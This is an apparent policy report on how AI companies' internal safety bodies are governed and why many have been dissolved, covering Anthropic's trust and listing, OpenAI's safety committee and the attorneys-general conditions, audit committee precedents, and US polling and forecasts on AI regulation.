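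The trust's majority is less secure than the seat count suggests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust has four of the seven board seats. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, however, the trust elects only three directors by itself. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

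If the trust and the founders disagree, the trust can therefore count on only three of seven votes. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would also need the seventh director's vote. If that director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace them without the committee's agreement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that non-founder employees have a separate class of stock that votes only on certain specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to weaken the trust work at the company it is supposed to check. The trust is still harder to overrule because both groups must agree, and employees may care more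 about safety than outside investors do. But employees also own a lot of stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees did the most to defeat that company's board.

The trust's position should improve with time. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

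He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the health executive, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Those who left include Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. Because trustees choose their own successors, a trust like this can change a great deal without losing any of its powers.

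There is no publicly known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management on an important decision. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told HeadTopics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Ben & Jerry's independent board is a partial precedent for safety boards inside AI companies. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, the merger agreement gave this board responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did. But Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company in 2022, over the board's objections, and in 2025 a new owner introduced term limits that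 made the board's chair ineligible. The agreement kept the board in existence for 25 years but did not stop the owners from bypassing the board.

### Conditions from the attorneys general

Two state attorneys general have a say in the future of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a kind of protection that Anthropic's trust lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. In late 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

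In October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The main conditions on safety were:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
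- The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- The attorneys general receive notice before major changes to the company's governance.

OpenAI's directors can no longer quietly abolish the safety committee by a vote, as they could in 2024. The main weakness is that almost the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's board when the agreement took effect. The agreement's conditions required at least two directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but still allowed most to serve on both.

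Enforcement also depends on elected officials. A new attorney general might have other priorities or want the company to expand in the state. Fortune reports that one scholar expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement at some point. They are at least outside the company and could refuse.

### Committees that the law requires

An internal oversight body can be compulsory and still fail, as some company audit committees have. Enron had an audit committee long before it collapsed in 2001, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school. The committee met regularly while executives hid the company's debts.

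Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent audit committees a condition of listing on an American stock exchange. Members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it must have a way for employees to report accounting problems in confidence. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. A chief executive who abolished the committee would put the company's listing at risk.

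Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but no exchange rule requires it or restricts who may sit on it. One of its two members runs a drug company, and the other used to work in the White House. Nasdaq does have rules for other board committees. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, so she could not sit on that one.

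Making a committee compulsory protects its existence but does not guarantee that it does anything useful. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from their actual work. Mark Beasley and colleagues looked for this in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009) by interviewing 42 audit committee members, mostly about their work after the 2002 law, and found a mixture of serious checking and ceremony.

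Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues interviewed experienced auditors for a 2010 study. The auditors thought that audit committees had become much more active and expert since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but many said that management still strongly influenced which auditor the company hired. In 2005, Roberta Romano reviewed studies from before the law and found that most showed no clear benefit from making every member of an audit committee independent.

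An AI safety committee would have a harder task than an audit committee. Auditors work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, and a later restatement of the accounts can expose their mistakes. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough to release. Still, a compulsory committee with its own budget and a confidential channel for staff would fix some of the weaknesses that ended the executive-level bodies. The White House accord also calls for a board committee, but a company that signed it loses nothing by ignoring that part.

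| Body | Who could end it | What tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Executives | Staff protest over a member | Dissolved after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018 | Chief executive | Plan for armed drones | Most members resigned in 2022 |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Managers | Rush to release OpenAI's models | Closed in 2023 |
| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2019 | Managers | Shift to generative AI products | Split up in 2023 |
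| OpenAI's superalignment team, 2023 | Executives | Competition for computing power | Dissolved after ten months |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its own directors | Dismissal of the chief executive | Survived with new members |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 | Directors, with notice to two attorneys general since 2025 | None known in public | Survives |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | None known in public | Survives, with new terms |
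| Audit committees of listed companies | Congress or the securities regulator | Pressure from management | Survive, with mixed quality |

### What a share listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, though Google and Meta also train advanced models and went public long ago. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027.

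New investors have almost no direct power over Anthropic's safety arrangements. They cannot outvote the founders or the trust, and issuing more shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's duty to balance profit with public benefit could lead some investors to value the stock less. The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, so any such discount was too small to spoil the sale.

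Anthropic can face financial pressure from sources other than shareholders' votes. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments covers the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months, but the company cannot meet later payments unless revenue keeps growing quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said the company would like to borrow. A long pause in releasing models would alarm suppliers and lenders, even if the trust supported it.

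Employees also feel this pressure. The listing made thousands of them rich on paper, but most cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days. If the trust forced out a popular chief executive during that time, the shares could lose value before employees could sell them.

A listing also helps people who care about safety in some ways. The filing revealed terms of the trust that critics had been asking about for years. Listing also lets more shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. The general public still cannot sue, and shareholders would find it hard to win because the law protects directors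 who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

OpenAI would face similar issues if it went public. The nonprofit's share of the company's value would shrink, but the conditions from 2025 protect the nonprofit's right to choose the directors. Those directors would have to justify an expensive delay to many more investors than now.

### Commitments that end before the body does

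An internal safety body can outlast the promises it was meant to protect. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Employees told one long-time critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

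Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By then investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion.

Anthropic argued mainly that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest precautions would then set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the strongest safeguards were too difficult for a single company to achieve. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing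 safety goals and regular risk reports.

If several companies are a few months apart, a pause by one delays dangerous technology only slightly, and that company loses much of its influence. This argument against pausing alone is serious, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic hoped that its pledge would encourage others to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google did publish comparable policies. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its own so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. When each company's promise depends on what its rivals do, the least careful company can lead the others to loosen their standards.

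The trust and the board both still existed when Anthropic changed the policy. The earlier policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. The trustees may have found the company's reasons convincing, or they may have objected but been unable to stop it.

A company's commitments can also outlast its advisory board. Axon's ethics board fell apart in 2022, but the company kept face recognition off its body cameras, as the board had proposed, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it in December 2025. In 2018, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons. The list stayed in place for almost six years after Google's advisory council ended, until the company removed it in February 2025.

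California law now gives AI companies' safety policies limited protection. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it substantially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its framework, but the company may still weaken the framework if it discloses the change and explains it.

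### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei's essay also asked for coordination across the industry and between governments.

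Embedded evaluators could see more than inspectors who test a finished model, because they could watch training and look at internal experiments, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In that respect they would resemble the visiting teams of the nuclear industry's self-policing institute.

Progress since September seems to have been slow. Anthropic still intended to host evaluators when it filed in October to list its shares, but it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, according to Mowshowitz. A 4 December Associated Press report on AI oversight mentioned no evaluator already working inside either company.

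These promises will produce a working oversight body only when a contract or company policy specifies who the evaluators are, which systems they can see, whether they can publish findings without the company's approval, and who can end the arrangement. If the company can cancel the contract whenever it likes, the evaluators will be no better protected than an internal team.

### Why some internal bodies fail

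We cannot estimate a survival rate from these cases, because journalists are much more likely to report that a safety team has closed than that it is still working. Suppose 100 companies each have a safety team with a 10 per cent chance of closing in any year. After five years, about 41 teams will have closed. If newspapers report three-quarters of the closures but mention only one in ten of the surviving teams, readers will know of about 31 closures and six survivors, and the failure rate will look like 84 per cent instead of 41. The cases can still help to test explanations for why safety bodies fail.

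Competition is the best-supported explanation for why companies drop safety teams and pledges. Microsoft closed its ethics team while it was hurrying to release OpenAI's models, and Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason for dropping its pledge. But competition explains little about Google's council, which ended because of arguments over a member, or Axon's board, which ended because of arguments over a product. OpenAI also strengthened its safety committee in 2024 and 2025, even though competition among developers was intense.

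Investor pressure is harder to distinguish from the ambitions of a company's leaders. Microsoft and other investors helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders could not have forced him to break up the Responsible AI team. Giving founders control, as Anthropic has done, protects safety work from impatient shareholders, but the founders can still change their minds about it.

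Several of OpenAI's teams closed when their leaders left, but the departures may partly reflect problems that already existed. Leike left because he disagreed with the company's priorities, and the superalignment team had already failed to get the computing power it needed. A team with its own budget and a rule for replacing its head would be more likely to survive a resignation.

Publicity led Google to dissolve its council within days, but at Axon the resignations drew attention to the armed drone project and made it harder to continue. Although members of an advisory board can resign only once, they may have the most influence when they do.

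Structures backed by legal duties have the best record of lasting, though there are few cases. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after two attorneys general became involved, and companies that are required to have an audit committee keep one. In both cases, someone outside the company could penalize it. The executives who closed the teams at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI faced some bad press but didn't need anyone's permission.

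## Polls, expert surveys and forecasts

Most Americans support government oversight of AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,509 adults from February 2026. Eighty per cent, including 79 per cent of Republicans, favoured a new federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", recommend policies and enforce regulation. The survey also found that 78 per cent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before being used, and 74 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

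These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold the view. The respondents had all signed up to online survey panels, and weighting by age or education cannot correct for whatever makes someone join a panel. The researchers also chose proposals that voters of both parties had liked in earlier surveys. The question lists useful things an agency might do but does not mention its budget or the delays it might cause.

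Support is lower when the question describes no agency. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65 per cent of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found in October that nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia said the government should do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Among Republicans 61 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent of Democrats. That gap is much wider than in the February survey, perhaps because some Republicans took "doing more" as a criticism of their president.

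### Costs, rivals and who decides

Support for AI safeguards falls only a little when a poll question mentions a trade-off. In a Quinnipiac University poll from about the start of October 2026, 91 per cent said it was important for the United States to have safeguards on AI. Eighty-six per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this might slow development, and 81 per cent put safety above staying ahead in the innovation race, according to the news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

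Mentioning China makes less difference than the companies' arguments suggest. In the same poll, 69 per cent called it important to keep competing with China, so many people want both. An AP-NORC poll used a stricter measure, asking what was "extremely" or "very" important. About eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control and slightly under half of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75 per cent of each party's voters preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

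Hearing opposing arguments does not seem to change many minds. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, 60 to 64 per cent of people found the arguments against a ban convincing, but 74 per cent ultimately favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it.

All these questions mention a mild drawback that falls on someone else. None asks whether people would accept a more expensive chatbot or a lost job at a local company. As far as the published results show, the pollsters also didn't randomly split the sample and mention the drawback to only one half, which would be the proper way to measure how mentioning it affects people's answers.

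Support for AI oversight is much lower when it means giving the government the final say. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June. It found that 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one, but only 49 per cent would give the government the final say in a dispute.

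In an experiment in seven countries, people's choices between AI policies depended more on whether a policy put safety or innovation first than on whether governments or companies were in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary policies in December 2025 and asked which they preferred. The policies varied at random on those two features and on whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first policies about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Their preference for government over companies was only about a quarter as large, and for AI in the workplace they had no clear preference between the two.

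Voters are therefore much more certain that AI should be safe than that a government body should ensure that it is. Many of the 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll might be satisfied with private auditors, which is roughly what the White House accord offers.

Polls on state laws also bear on the bargain Congress is considering. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, 20 per cent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules. Preemption with nothing in return is thus very unpopular, but the half who would let states act in the meantime might accept it as part of a law that created a real federal regulator.

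### The November exit poll

Politicians are most likely to quote the figure from NBC's midterm exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent said "crucial" and 33 per cent said "major". They say the question was about data centres alone, whereas Crowell & Moring say it covered both AI and data centres.

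When voters could call any number of issues a major factor, roughly nine in ten named government corruption and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters have to choose one issue, few choose AI. In June, only 1 per cent picked it as their top issue from a list of 16, and 4 per cent put it first or second, according to Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). CNN's exit poll also asked for a single top concern. The six answers reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the economy at 39 per cent to crime at 3 per cent, add up to 100 per cent, so AI was apparently not an option.

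The 56 per cent also combines people with different worries, such as losing control of AI and paying higher electricity bills. In the NBC poll 76 per cent would oppose a data centre in their own community. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Blocking a data centre does not create oversight of the models that would have run in it, and the developer can build elsewhere.

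The exit poll is not evidence of support for CAISI, a licensing authority or any other body. It may still affect the chance of adoption, because legislators respond to what they believe an election meant. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. Belief in such a mandate could get a bill a hearing, but it doesn't help legislators choose between an audit requirement and a new agency.

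### From majority support to law

Large majorities often fail to get what they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked whether 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. When about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43 per cent of the time. Americans surveyed by the Program for Public Consultation in competitive states and districts gave a similar estimate. On average, they thought federal officials decide as the majority would 35 per cent of the time.

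Gilens and Page then compared the influence on policy of middle-income people, people richer than 90% of the population, and major interest groups. After they accounted for the rich and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect.

In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied using the same data. They found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. In the 185 cases where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. This is a strong reply to the claim that the rich rule America, but it does not show that the public gets its way, since both groups can want a change that is never adopted.

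Wealthy voters are probably not the main obstacle to AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, but more strongly preferred government control to company control. The finding about interest groups matters more, because a few developers would bear most of the costs of regulation.

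The 43 per cent is not a base rate for an AI agency. It is far above the 5 per cent per Congress that seems reasonable for a serious bill, partly because any of several bills, or an executive order, could bring about the change described in a poll question, and partly because pollsters tend to ask about matters already in the news.

How much voters care about an issue, which political scientists call its salience, helps explain why some popular proposals pass and others do not. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies. The law matched majority opinion only about half the time, and did so more often on issues that got more attention. The best-known federal example of a popular proposal failing is background checks for gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans supported extending them in 2013, but the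 bill got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60.

A legislator can lose votes by backing an AI regulator that most voters support, if opponents care more about the issue. Suppose that 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters support the regulator and 20,000 oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 15 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs it gains 1,600 votes and loses 3,000. If the share of supporters who would change their vote rises to 5 per cent, the legislator gains 4,000 votes, more than the 3,000 lost, though support in polls is still 80 per cent. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in could hardly have raised support much, because it was already so high, but it could have raised the number of people whose vote would depend on the issue.

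*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well software can analyse policy, scored eleven real AI measures on public salience and cost to industry. Governments had adopted all three measures with high salience and low cost, such as bans on deepfakes. Four of the five measures with expert support, low salience and high cost had failed. The exception was a binding transparency rule for general-purpose models, whose success the paper attributes to a strong regional culture of regulation. Eleven measures are very few, and anyone who knows which ones passed may score those as more salient. Still, the pattern is consistent with California's record of passing duties but not boards.

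### What experts think is feasible

Surveys of AI experts usually ask what companies or governments ought to do, and near-unanimous agreement in one such survey was a poor guide to how soon legislators would act. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, and 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should have outside audits of their models. Three years later, Illinois had passed a law that requires such audits from 2028, while California's legislators had dropped the requirement twice.

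In April 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to take part in a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. They rated how probable and how desirable various developments were from 1 to 5, and explained their answers.

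The experts tended to think the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens more say, were less likely to happen. They also agreed that whether European rules stay useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. Late preparations have since helped to delay the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which seems to support that view.

The panel was small, and only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second, so it provides little evidence about what companies would resist. A score of 4 for "likely" is also hard to use in a forecast, because one expert may mean 60 per cent by it and another 85.

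### How to read a forecast

Forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, produce probabilities. These are usable only with their date, the number of forecasters and the resolution rule, which defines what counts as a yes. A forecast about Congress from October 2026 predates the Democrats' victory. If only a dozen people contributed to a forecast, one newcomer can shift it noticeably.

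Suppose forecasters give a 20 per cent chance that Congress will create an AI regulator by statute within two years. If the yearly chance h is constant, then

(1 − h)² = 0.80, so h = 1 − √0.80, or about 10.6 per cent.

The annual chance is slightly more than 10 per cent because the second year's chance applies only if no law passed in the first. At the same rate, the chance of a law passing within five years would be 43 per cent.

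A constant rate is a doubtful assumption here, because a president who might veto the law leaves office in January 2029. At a constant rate, a forecast of about 10 per cent over two years becomes 23 per cent over five. If the yearly chance instead rises from 5 to 15 per cent after the second year, the five-year figure is 45 per cent.

The resolution rule can matter just as much. If Congress put CAISI into law with a larger budget, a question about "a federal AI statute" would probably resolve yes and one about "a new AI regulator" no. In Europe, a question about whether the Commission will fine a developer by the end of 2027 has a clear answer, but a no could mean that the AI Office was timid or that companies complied.

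It is much easier to write a good forecasting question about whether a body will be created than about whether it will last. A law has a signing date, and forecasters learn within a year or two whether they were right. A question about whether a proposed body will last ten years is void if the body is never created, so most of the effort may be wasted. Betting markets are also poorly suited to long-term questions. If a body has an 80 per cent chance of surviving ten years and savings earn 4 per cent a year, a contract that pays $1 on survival is worth only about 54 cents today. Reading that price as a probability would greatly understate the body's chance of surviving.

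Even a well-run question about survival can miss hollowing-out. The table shows how two possible questions about CAISI would resolve.

| What happens | Does CAISI still exist? | Has it published tests of two American models this year? |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a new name and carries on testing and publishing | Depends on the rule | Yes |
| It keeps its office but publishes no evaluations | Yes | No |
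| The White House absorbs it and goes on publishing its tests | Probably no | Depends on the rule |
| The Commerce Department closes it | No | No |

The centre's recent history is closest to the second row, and its name has also changed. A forecaster interested in whether oversight will continue should therefore ask about published evaluations, staff numbers or a permanent director, and the rule for resolving the question should say that a change of name does not matter. Where no current forecast meets these conditions, base rates for how often bills pass and how long agencies last are a better starting point than any poll.
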